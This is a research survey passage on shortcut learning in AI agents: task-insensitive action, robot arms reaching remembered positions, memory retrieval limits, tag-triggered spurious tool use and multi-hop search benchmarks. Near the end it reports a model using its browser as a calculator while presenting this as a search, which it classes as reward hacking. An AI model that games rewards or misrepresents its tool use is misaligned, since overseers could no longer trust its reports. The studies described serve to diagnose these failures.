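Nobody seems to have run LOOKOUT on a large current model. On the ordinary benchmark, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* that two such models did well, with GPT-5.6-Sol solving 94.7% of 150 ALFWorld games and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 91.3%. If Chen and Chen are right, these scores don't show how closely the models observe the room.

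### Acting without a task

Liu and colleagues examined another part of the input, the task description. They took 400 situations from recorded attempts at three benchmarks: 150 from ALFWorld, 150 from ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments) and 100 from WebShop (a simulated online store). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the earlier actions, current observation and available actions unchanged. The prompt allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting. Five models each gave ten responses to every situation.

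| Model | Acted in ALFWorld | Acted in ScienceWorld | Acted in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

In most of the remaining cases, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash responded with a question about what the task was. The models often wrote that something was missing. DeepSeek took 960 actions in WebShop and wrote in 920 of them that it lacked the requirements. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated a goal, but it treated its own selection of grey one step earlier as evidence that the user wanted a grey curtain, and bought it.

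The models acted more readily when the situation suggested a next step. If an agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open it. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of such ALFWorld situations, but in only 28.9% of those where it still had to choose an object or destination. Liu and colleagues partly sorted the ALFWorld situations by hand after the fact, which could have exaggerated the contrast. In WebShop, where they fixed the groups in advance, the difference was much smaller (100% versus 89.2%).

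Continuing without a task is not always a mistake. Opening a safe does no harm, and the earlier actions came from an agent that knew the goal, so they are evidence of that goal. But not asking can make an agent fail. In a separate test on full ScienceWorld episodes, Liu and colleagues left out details such as which box an object should go in. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, although it could have asked for the missing details. It failed 62 episodes that it had solved with the full description, and in 59 of them it never asked.

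Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with a different, complete one for which the recorded next action was wrong. This is better evidence that a model neglects the task, because the model has the correct information. They tested seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, while training them to imitate recorded attempts. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong, recorded action in 0.6% of responses before training and 14.3% after. Ministral-8B's rate rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. The rate increased in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

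A plausible explanation is that the surroundings in a recorded attempt usually predict the next action, so a model can learn to imitate the attempt without checking the task. Training a model to restate the task first doesn't solve this. One Qwen3-8B model trained this way correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

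Models that control robots behave similarly. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. The most widely used benchmark for such models, LIBERO, tests them in simulation on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects further, and the scores of models that had exceeded 90% on the standard tasks dropped sharply. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero and the newer π0.5 to 38%. In one demonstration, the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the model was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached for the empty spot. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

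Robot models seem to use the instruction only when they need it to identify the task. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the same scene allows ten goals, and only the instruction specifies which one applies. In another, the layout of the objects is enough to identify the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the model OpenVLA-OFT follows a swapped instruction in the first group and ignores it in the second.

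A robot arm may reach for an object's old location even when the model controlling it has located the object in its new one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five almost always closed the gripper at the old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. In π0.5, the instruction can influence the arm directly or through the image, and the route through the image helps locate the named object. The researchers blocked each route in turn and used a stricter count of successful reaches, which gave the unmodified model 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced the count to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 had located the object in many of its failures, but a remembered position overrode that information.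 In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because the object was at the remembered position.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate with altered camera angles rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of the earlier failures probably came from not having seen such views in training. The same training helped much less when the robot arm started in an unusual position, raising success from 21.7% to 30.3%.

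## Memory questions that share words with the stored fact

An assistant that talks to someone for months can't reread every conversation before each reply, so developers often give it a long-term memory outside the model. A program stores past conversations whole or as short notes. When the user asks a question, a search retrieves the stored entries most similar to it, often five or ten, and the model uses them to answer. The search may compare words, as BM25 does, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

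Word matching works best when the question is worded like the stored fact. *LMEB* (2026) reprints a question from LongMemEval, a popular memory benchmark, about how many weeks ago the user met an aunt and received a crystal chandelier. Few other conversations are likely to mention a chandelier, so a system can find the right one mostly by matching words.

Suppose a user mentions having a cat and asks weeks later whether lilies would make a good centerpiece. The cat should change the answer because many lilies are toxic to cats, but neither message includes that fact, and the question doesn't mention animals or poison. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Keep It InMind* to explain why similarity is a poor guide to what an assistant needs to remember.

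### How far keyword search gets

Plain keyword search does fairly well on the older benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations with about 2,000 questions. In *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*, Lysenstøen (2026) found that BM25, a keyword search method, ranked a session with the answer first for 64.0% of these questions, better than five of the six embedding models tested. On 150 LongMemEval questions, BM25's top five results included 94.8% of the relevant sessions, which Lysenstøen attributes to heavy overlap in wording between questions and answers.

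Keyword search also matters to systems that have other tools. *MemPro* (2026) reports that removing BM25 from its memory agent lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 84.93% to 72.25%, while removing embedding search lowered it by only about two points. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi et al., 2026) tested agents on 116 LongMemEval questions with either embedding search or grep, a command that finds exact text. When the results went straight into the conversation, grep gave higher accuracy for every combination of model and agent software. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex answered 93.1% of the questions correctly with grep and 75.9% with embeddings, but its grep score fell to 55.2% when it had to read the results from a file. An agent using grep can try several search words, though, which makes this a more capable method than a single BM25 query.

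In *SmartSearch*, Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026) looked for the shortest series of searches that would retrieve the evidence for each LoCoMo question. They found one for 1,317 of 1,536 questions, and exact word matching was enough for 98.9% of those. But word matching returned 431 of a conversation's 601 passages on average, and the first relevant one was typically around 195th in the list. A trained ranking model had to move it up to about eighth.

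Finding the right session doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 LoCoMo questions. The model answered 64% correctly using BM25's results and 81% using those of E-mem, a more elaborate memory system. Keyword search does especially badly when the answer combines several remarks. It recovers only about 13% of the relevant remarks for LoCoMo's 281 questions of that kind, according to a preprint abstract on PREreview.

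BM25 can score about as well as the best memory systems even when a benchmark is hard. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can infer habits from weak, scattered evidence. With one model, BM25 scored only 32.50%, and the best of eight memory methods scored 33.06%.

### Questions that share nothing with the fact

Li, Du and colleagues designed their benchmark, InMind, to remove this resemblance. Language models used passages from public documents, such as food-allergy guidance and workplace safety rules, to write a personal fact, a direct question asking for it, and an indirect question whose answer the fact should change. Of the 1,000 candidates, the researchers discarded 700 in which BM25 or a small embedding model found an obvious match between the fact and the indirect question. Checks for contradictions and expert review left 113, and the experts wrote 12 more.

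In the test, the user mentions the fact in the ninth of 47 chat sessions, and the questions come after the last session. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, writes all the answers. As a control, it also answers the indirect questions with the fact in its prompt.

One user has a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. The memory system xMemory recalled the allergy when asked about it, but it gave a macaron recipe with 110 grams of almond flour and no warning. It suggested a mango filling because of the user's "mango obsession", so it had retrieved a memory about food, but not the allergy.

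The table gives the main results. Of the six memory systems, HippoRAG 2 links facts in a graph, MemoryOS keeps a user profile alongside its other records, and A-RAG is an agent that runs its own searches. The other three store different kinds of notes. Figures for systems that use embeddings are from the larger of two embedding models.

| Method | Direct question answered | Fact retrieved for indirect question | Indirect question answered |
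|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| BM25 | 53.6% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |

The systems failed the indirect questions because their search almost never found the fact when the user asked about something else. The reasoning is evidently not what makes these questions hard, because GPT-5-mini gets 84.0% of them right when it can see the fact. The systems had also stored the facts, since most of them could answer the direct questions.

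Some methods scored higher on answering indirect questions than on retrieving the facts needed to answer them. This should be impossible, because an answer counts as correct only if the system retrieved the fact. GPT-5-mini was also the judge, and it sometimes gave credit for general warnings unrelated to the user's history. An expert who checked 100 of these verdicts found 15 errors, all in the methods' favor. The retrieval column is more reliable, with 3 errors in 100.

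The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those on which similarity search looked likely to fail, so InMind can't measure how often such searches fail in ordinary use. The selection does remove surface cues much more thoroughly than earlier benchmarks did. *T-Mem* (2026) uses LoCoMo-Plus, an extension of LoCoMo whose added questions relate to the stored fact through a story or a cause instead of shared words. But when Li and colleagues compared the benchmarks with a fresh embedding model, only in InMind was the needed fact no more similar to the question than unrelated memories were.

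### Whether more searching would help

A-RAG can search by keyword or embedding, read what it finds, and repeat this up to fifteen times, but it answered only 4.8% of the indirect questions with the smaller embedding model and 7.2% with the larger one. Li and colleagues argue that more searching can't help when every query starts from the same wording. An agent asked about lilies will search for lilies, flowers and centerpieces, none of which resemble a note about a cat. They argue that even a search for what could make lilies dangerous to this user would fail, because no stored note resembles that question. A search for whether the user has a cat would succeed, but the agent would have to think of cats first.

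However, an agent can write its own queries, so it doesn't have to use the user's wording. It could first list who lilies might harm and then search for each one. Li and colleagues discuss this idea but did not test it, because they ran A-RAG with its default question-answering prompt. They object that listing hazards is guesswork and therefore unreliable where safety matters.

Their results suggest that it would help at least somewhat. A-RAG answered over 90% of the direct questions, so it can usually find a fact once it has the right query. Some evidence also suggests that the model can think of the hazard. When the judge ignored whether A-RAG had retrieved the fact, it found the right warning in 28.0% of the answers with the smaller embedding model and 29.6% with the larger, but the searches had retrieved the fact in only 5.6% and 11.2% of cases. So in roughly a fifth of the tasks, the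 model seems to have raised the hazard without knowing that it applied to the user. The true share may be lower, because this judge was also too generous in 8 of 100 checked cases. In the macaron task, for example, A-RAG warned that macarons contain almonds and eggs, in case anyone had allergies. It could have searched the user's history for allergies.

A fixed checklist of searches might work even when the model can't guess the specific hazard. Li and colleagues give ten example facts, including a Halal diet, a job offer from Google, a two-year-old child and a pending immigration application. All ten concern the user's health, work, family, religion, legal status or possessions, so an agent could cover them with six broad searches. Those searches might still miss the right entry among nearly 500, and nobody appears to have tried this approach.

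The researchers did test one remedy, a text file of up to 200 lines that the model always sees. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote the file, keeping any fact that would change its advice or that it could upset or harm the user by forgetting. With this file, it answered 68.8% of the indirect questions. The instruction suits InMind unusually well because many of InMind's facts concern safety. A file of fixed length would also fill up over years of use. Still, the result supports the view that most failures came from the search.

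### Facts in the background

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies how openly a user reveals a fact. Its 648 generated chat sessions, for 20 fictional users, include photos and voice messages. A fact is explicit if the user states it or if it is the main subject of a photo. An implicit fact appears only in the background, on at least three occasions. For example, one user talks about curtains and bookshelves while someone chops and fries food nearby, and a later question is about the user's cooking habits. The cue missing from implicit facts is an open statement, whereas in InMind the missing cue is a resemblance between question and fact.

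The main tests use text-only memory systems, so other models first captioned the images and sounds. The table shows average accuracy on three types of four-option multiple-choice questions: those about specific people or things, long-term habits, and recommendations.

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: explicit | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: implicit | GPT-5.4-mini: explicit | GPT-5.4-mini: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
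| No history | 30.0% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Full Memory | 76.9% | 38.3% | 72.4% | 37.5% |
| Plain embedding search | 72.2% | 33.7% | 70.4% | 38.4% |
| Generative Agents | 49.9% | 29.5% | 56.4% | 37.2% |
| Reflexion | 76.8% | 38.3% | 74.8% | 41.9% |
| MemGPT | 76.9% | 38.5% | 71.1% | 38.1% |
| A-Mem | 67.6% | 32.2% | 74.2% | 41.6% |
| MemoryOS | 32.3% | 22.1% | 34.9% | 30.3% |
| Correct evidence supplied | 85.0% | 80.8% | 83.4% | 78.4% |

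People who read the histories as text scored 83.2% on the explicit questions and 82.8% on the implicit ones. Most systems with Qwen3.6 scored roughly half as high on the implicit questions as on the explicit ones. In the text version, therefore, the difficulty of the questions for people doesn't indicate how much the systems depend on the fact being stated openly.

This comparison should be treated with caution because only three people took part and the explicit and implicit questions are not matched pairs. People's explicit and implicit averages are so close partly because they did better on implicit recommendations than explicit ones (81.5% against 74.9%) but worse on implicit questions about specific people and things (84.7% against 90.2%). The setup also limited the text that each system recalled to 4,096 words, while people could read everything. It is unclear which captions people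 read, and caption detail can greatly affect scores. On questions with evidence in images, Qwen3.6's average on implicit facts rose from 26.9% with brief captions to 46.4% with detailed ones.

People also lose their advantage when they get the original photos and recordings. Their accuracy falls from 80.2% on explicit questions to 54.2% on implicit ones. Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process images and sound directly, had a similar drop in accuracy, from 79.3% to 51.4%, when it received the original media for entries found by a text search. A caption turns a faint sound into a plain phrase, which may be why people found the text version much easier. When given only the relevant evidence, still in its original form, people reached 87.9% on the implicit questions and Qwen3-Omni reached 65.8%. People apparently struggle mainly to notice the cues in a long history, while the model also struggles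 to interpret them.

### When a missing memory looks like caution

In CUE-Mem's fourth type of question, the right answer is that the history does not specify. One asks how a user cooks for a gathering of friends. The recordings suggest that the user often stir-fries at home, and one of the wrong options says so, but nothing in the history mentions cooking for friends.

On these questions, the systems' average accuracy was higher when the tempting memory was implicit, rising from 63.2% to 97.2% with Qwen3.6 and from 38.1% to 80.2% with GPT-5.4-mini. Hu and colleagues explain that the systems often missed the implicit memory, so it couldn't mislead them. The clearest case is MemoryOS with Qwen3.6, which correctly declined to answer 99.6% of the time when the tempting memory was implicit but scored 22.1%, below chance, on the implicit questions that did have an answer. More detailed image captions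 helped the systems find implicit facts but reduced accuracy on the corresponding refusal questions from 82.0% to 67.6%.

LoCoMo has the same weakness. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of memory compression, leaves out 434 of LoCoMo's 1,935 text-only questions because a system gets full credit on them for replying that no information is available. A program that always gave this reply would pass all 434, or 22% of the total, without storing anything. Declining to answer is therefore good evidence of caution only if the system can use the same memory to answer questions that call for it.

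## Choosing a tool because of a tag in the prompt

Most of the agents in the earlier cases had their habits before anyone tested them, so it is hard to say how those habits arose. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a habit by training an agent on questions marked with an irrelevant tag. They then tested whether the tag alone could make the agent choose the wrong tool.

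They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. This kind of training makes whatever a model did in its rewarded attempts more likely, including steps that didn't contribute to the answer.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. It trained on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where a search usually helps, and 500 math problems from the DeepMath dataset, where Python usually helps. In each training run, the researchers added one tag to every question in one half and left the other half unchanged.

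Three of the tags suggest searching. Two appear before the question: the line `Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]` and the word `[REFERENCE]`. The third is an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags and write nothing after it, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others suggest programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the line `#!/usr/bin/python3` that opens many scripts, and the word `[CODE]`. The agent didn't need any of these tags, since it could tell a factual question from a math problem by reading it.

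### Measuring spurious tool use

Yang and colleagues call tool use spurious if it meets two conditions. Adding the tag makes the agent much more likely to choose the tool for the same question, and using the tool gives no better chance of a right answer than not using it. For a question q, a tag a and a tool T:

P(T | q, a) ≫ P(T | q)

P(correct | q, T) ≤ P(correct | q, not T)

The second condition covers tool calls that do no harm. An agent can search the web while working on a math problem, ignore the results and still solve it. That attempt gets the full reward, so the unnecessary search doesn't lower the agent's score.

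The researchers therefore measured tool calls as well as accuracy. They used paired edits, giving the agent each test question with and without the tag, and calculated the difference between the two tool-call rates. One test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the agent had not trained on. After training with the web-index tag, the agent's search rate on GSM8K was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. The table shows the results for all three search tags on GSM8K and on DeepMath test problems.

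| Tag | Test | Search rate with tag | Search rate without tag | Difference (points) | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
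| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 | 81.6% | 93.4% |

Training on tagged questions created the habit. Before any training, adding a search tag changed the search rate by less than half a point. In an agent trained on the same questions without tags, adding one changed the rate by less than two points, so learning to search is not enough to make an agent react to words like "web index".

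With the web-index tag, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39 points but accuracy fell by only 1.4, so accuracy alone would hardly reveal the shortcut. With the answer-format tag, the search rate on GSM8K rose by only 9.5 points but accuracy fell by 11.8, so unneeded searches probably don't explain the whole loss. The tag may also have triggered other behavior from the factual questions, such as giving a short answer without working through the steps.

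### Why the Python tags had little effect

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the programming tags to the math problems and then testing the agent on factual questions. The notebook header changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3 points on Natural Questions, and `[CODE]` changed it by 0.7. On 2Wiki, a second set of factual questions, the changes were −0.3 and 3.8 points. The script line had larger effects, at 5.2 and 4.6 points, but its effects were similar (4.1 and 5.3 points) on an agent trained without tags.

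Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that the agent links a tag to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well, a condition they call task competence.

The training method may explain this. It compares eight attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts at a factual question use search and three are right, while only one of the four without search is right. Training will then make searching more likely for prompts like this one, and the prompt includes the tag. If attempts at a math problem succeed equally often with and without Python, training doesn't favor Python, so the tag can't become associated with it.

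The condition for a shortcut seems to be that using the tool raised the agent's reward during training, whatever its final level of skill, so "competence" is a slightly misleading word for it. Before training, the agent correctly answered 58.2% of the DeepMath test problems and 25.4% of the Natural Questions ones. After training without tags, it correctly answered 56.4% and 55.2%. It ended up about equally accurate on both, and the main difference is that it had improved only on the factual questions.

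### Swapping the tags

The two experiments differed in their tags as well as in what the agent learned, so the programming tags might have been bad cues. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the tags, putting the programming tags on the factual questions and the search tags on the math problems. The table shows the range of differences, in percentage points, across three tags and two tests in each case.

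| Training questions with the tag | Unneeded calls measured | Search tags | Programming tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Searches on math problems | 7.7 to 39.2 | 0.0 to 3.5 |
| Math | Python calls on factual questions | −1.2 to 2.2 | −0.3 to 5.2 |

The top row shows that the tag's meaning matters a great deal. The agent learned to search in both cases, and the tags predicted the factual questions equally well, but only tags that suggest searching had a large effect. This is probably because the model already associated words like "reference" with looking things up, which made the link easier to learn. The researchers say that competence makes a shortcut possible and the tag's meaning affects its strength. Since the mismatched tags had almost no effect, it would be about as fair to say that a shortcut needs both competence and a tag with a fitting meaning.

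The evidence on competence is weaker. No tag produced a clear shortcut when attached to the math problems, which fits the explanation, but the math problems also involve a different tool and type of question. The evidence doesn't include an agent that does get better at math by using Python and trains with a programming tag. If that agent started running Python on tagged factual questions, the case for competence would be much stronger.

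The tag also has to reliably predict that a question is factual. In the main experiments, every tagged training question was factual. For the answer-format tag, the researchers lowered the share of tagged training questions that were factual in steps and measured the rise in searches on DeepMath.

| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Rise in search rate on DeepMath (points) | Rise in search rate on GSM8K (points) |
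|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappears between 80% and 70%. This result comes from a single tag and one training run at each level, so the threshold could well be different for other tags or longer training.

### Harder training, harder tests

These results are only weak evidence that hard tasks prevent shortcuts. The agent learned a shortcut on the factual questions and none on the math, but it learned little of anything from the math. A training task that is too hard to teach an agent when to use Python will also fail to teach it to use Python because of a tag. A proper test would train agents on easier and harder math problems until they improved on both, then compare how strongly each agent reacted to the tag.

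It is also unclear whether the tags have less effect on harder questions. GSM8K is much easier for this model than DeepMath, with accuracy near 90% versus under 60%. The web-index and reference tags had about two to three times as much effect on GSM8K as on DeepMath, but the answer-format tag had less than half as much. The tests also differ in ways other than difficulty. The agent had trained on DeepMath problems, usually with no tag and no need to search, which may have made it less likely to search on them. GSM8K problems are short stories about everyday things and may look more like factual questions.

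Other work suggests that models adjust their tool use only slightly to a question's difficulty. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python tool for GSM8K problems and sorted the problems by whether each model could usually solve them unaided. Six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, called the tool an average of 0.53 times on problems they could usually solve and 0.58 times on the rest. These calls are often unnecessary, but no tag in the prompt triggered them.

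### A penalty for unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the shortcut by changing the reward. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged each tool call during training. It saw the question, the name of the tool and what the agent had typed into it, and decided whether the call was necessary. Each unnecessary call cost the agent 0.5:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

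A right answer after one unnecessary search therefore earns 0.5. After two, it earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with no calls.

This tool-necessity reward almost eliminated the shortcut. On GSM8K with the web-index tag, the search rate fell from 40.1% under the ordinary reward to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Across all three tags and both math tests, adding a tag raised the search rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy with the tag was always higher than under the ordinary reward.

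However, the researchers report these results only for math, where searching is never useful, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. In the main experiment, no math problem had a search tag during training, so the judge could not penalize a search that a tag had triggered on a math problem. The penalty may therefore have worked partly by making the agent search less on the tagged factual questions. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the agent still searches when it should.

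The method also depends on how the judge decides whether a tool is necessary. Under its instructions, a tool is necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without it, and simple arithmetic and double-checking don't count. This is easy to decide for a web search on a math problem, but for a factual question it depends on what the agent knows.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* how much the need for a tool varies between models. They had four small models solve 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a calculator, and counted the calculator as necessary for a problem if the model got it wrong at least once. By this measure, Qwen3-8B needed it for 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. A judge that applies one standard to both would penalize the weaker model for calls it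 needs, or let the stronger one make calls it doesn't. Yang and colleagues describe their judge as a practical choice, not a definitive standard.

There are several ways to determine whether a model needs a tool without asking a judge. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares how well a model does with no tool and with a tool on every question. Unneeded calls can do harm: in one set of 150 cases where the model did well alone, the tool made the result worse in 32%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the model needs a tool.

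Zeng and colleagues used a much simpler penalty, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for a right answer for every tool call, needed or not. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 1.7 calls per problem, compared with 5.1 when trained on final answers alone, and its average accuracy on three math tests was only 1.1 points lower. They reason that a call is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the ratio of the penalty to the reward. Without a penalty, even a tiny gain makes a call worthwhile, and a useless call doesn't reduce the reward. A small fixed penalty should in principle discourage useless searches that a tag triggers, but they didn't test any tags. It would also discourage useful calls whose benefit is small.

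### Beyond a small model and artificial tags

The experiment was very small. The agent went through its 1,000 training questions about twice, in 30 steps, and the researchers trained each version only once. Results can differ noticeably between such runs. For example, the agents trained with the three search tags scored between 84.4% and 93.4% on GSM8K questions without a tag. Differences of a few points in the tables may be due to chance, but a rise of 20 or 39 points is less likely to be.

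The tags are also artificial, but a similar cue could easily arise by accident. Developers often combine training questions from several sources. If all the questions that need a search come from one source with its own answer format, that format will predict the search tool perfectly, as the tags did. Nobody seems to have tested whether this has happened in a large model, or repeated the tag experiment with a current one.

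Large models sometimes learn odd uses of tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, still found this in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from the later GPT-5.4. They class it as reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend) and do not link it to any cue in the prompt.

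Irrelevant details in a prompt can also affect models that were not specially trained with them. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions that needed no tool, with and without a related tool available. The share of right answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, could name an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy did not fall. Counting tool calls would have missed most of Flash-Lite's failures, whereas the web-index tag barely changed accuracy.

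## Search questions with many clues and one easy route

Designers of web-search benchmarks often try to make a question hard by adding clues and leaving out names, so that an agent has to find several facts in turn. One such question asks for a Canadian forestry union leader of the 1980s. Its clues include a city named after an Indigenous word for "grizzly bear", an airport whose temperature readings help to model evaporation from a lake, and a pickleball player who shares the leader's name. The question also quotes the leader's remark that the people of the province "want to work, not protest". In its second round of searches, an agent looked up that phrase with the union's initials and a city, and found Jack Munro's name in the results without needing the clues about the lake or the pickleball player.

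Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *FORT-Searcher* to show that a question's structural difficulty can be much greater than its realised difficulty. They explain how the gap arises, and they built a large set of questions meant to close it.

### Chains that models can cut short

The problem is older than search agents. HotpotQA, a dataset from 2018, consists mostly of "multi-hop" questions, which should require combining facts from two paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so the reader can answer without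 the paragraph about the reserve. Min and colleagues examined 100 questions of this type by hand and found that only 27 required both steps. A model that read each paragraph separately scored about as well as the best systems of the time.

Current models can also skip steps in these older datasets. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one step at a time, and counted how often this prevented a correct answer. On three standard multi-hop datasets, it did so an average of only 16.6% to 27.4% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text had almost no effect on accuracy.

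Memory probably explains part of this. According to *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), language models can answer 31% to 78% of the questions in such benchmarks without retrieving anything. Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 questions with invented names and added complete chains of evidence leading to wrong answers. Deleting one step of the evidence then prevented a correct answer in 94.4% of cases, up from 27.4%. With all the evidence, the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. Tao and colleagues made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

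Making questions harder doesn't always make every step necessary. Tao and colleagues also tested two datasets that other researchers had made harder with misleading passages. The models answered 63.8% of the questions in the harder dataset and 87.8% in the other, but deleting a step mattered slightly less in the harder one (43.5% against 48.9%). The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different questions.

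Search agents have to find their own evidence, but the wording of a question can still help them a lot. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) criticizes HotpotQA for questions that spell out each step of the search, such as one asking for the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. BrowseComp, a benchmark for web agents, instead lists attributes that together fit only the answer, so an agent can filter candidates without working out how the facts connect. A question without such hints would ask who Kane Cornes's father is. The researchers wrote 200 questions like this and hid names on Wikipedia pages so that an agent could discover each link only from the page before it. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56.0% correctly. The researchers didn't test the same questions with hints, so this score doesn't show how much hints help. All the models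 date from 2025 or earlier.

### The cheapest route to an answer

Deng and colleagues define how much searching a question requires by imagining an ideal searcher with no prior knowledge of the subject. It can search only with terms that appear in the question or in earlier results. It answers only when it has verified enough clues to rule out every other candidate.

For any set of clues P, Ans(P) is the set of candidates that fit all of them. P identifies the answer if Ans(P) contains just one candidate. A question can have many identifying sets, and the searcher needs to verify only one. If Q(P) is the smallest number of searches that can verify the clues in P, the cost of the cheapest route is:

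Q* = the smallest Q(P) among all identifying sets P

Two quantities put a floor under Q(P). Evidence dispersion, M(P), is the number of searches needed to collect evidence for every clue in P if all the search terms were available from the start. Dependency depth, D(P), is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each one needs a name or fact from the one before. (If there are several routes, D(P) comes from the route where this chain is shortest.) Any route has to collect all the evidence and complete its longest chain, so:

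Q(P) ≥ max(M(P), D(P))

Q* ≥ the smallest max(M(P), D(P)) among all identifying sets P

Suppose a question asks for a botanist and gives six clues. The numbers here are invented.

| Clue | Botanists who fit it |
|---|---|
| Was born in a port city | 4,000 |
| Taught at a university that has since closed | 900 |
| Had an advisor who died on an expedition | 60 |
| Wrote a book with a sibling | 40 |
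| Has a plant named after her by another of the advisor's students | 8 |
| Described exactly 213 species of moss | 1 |

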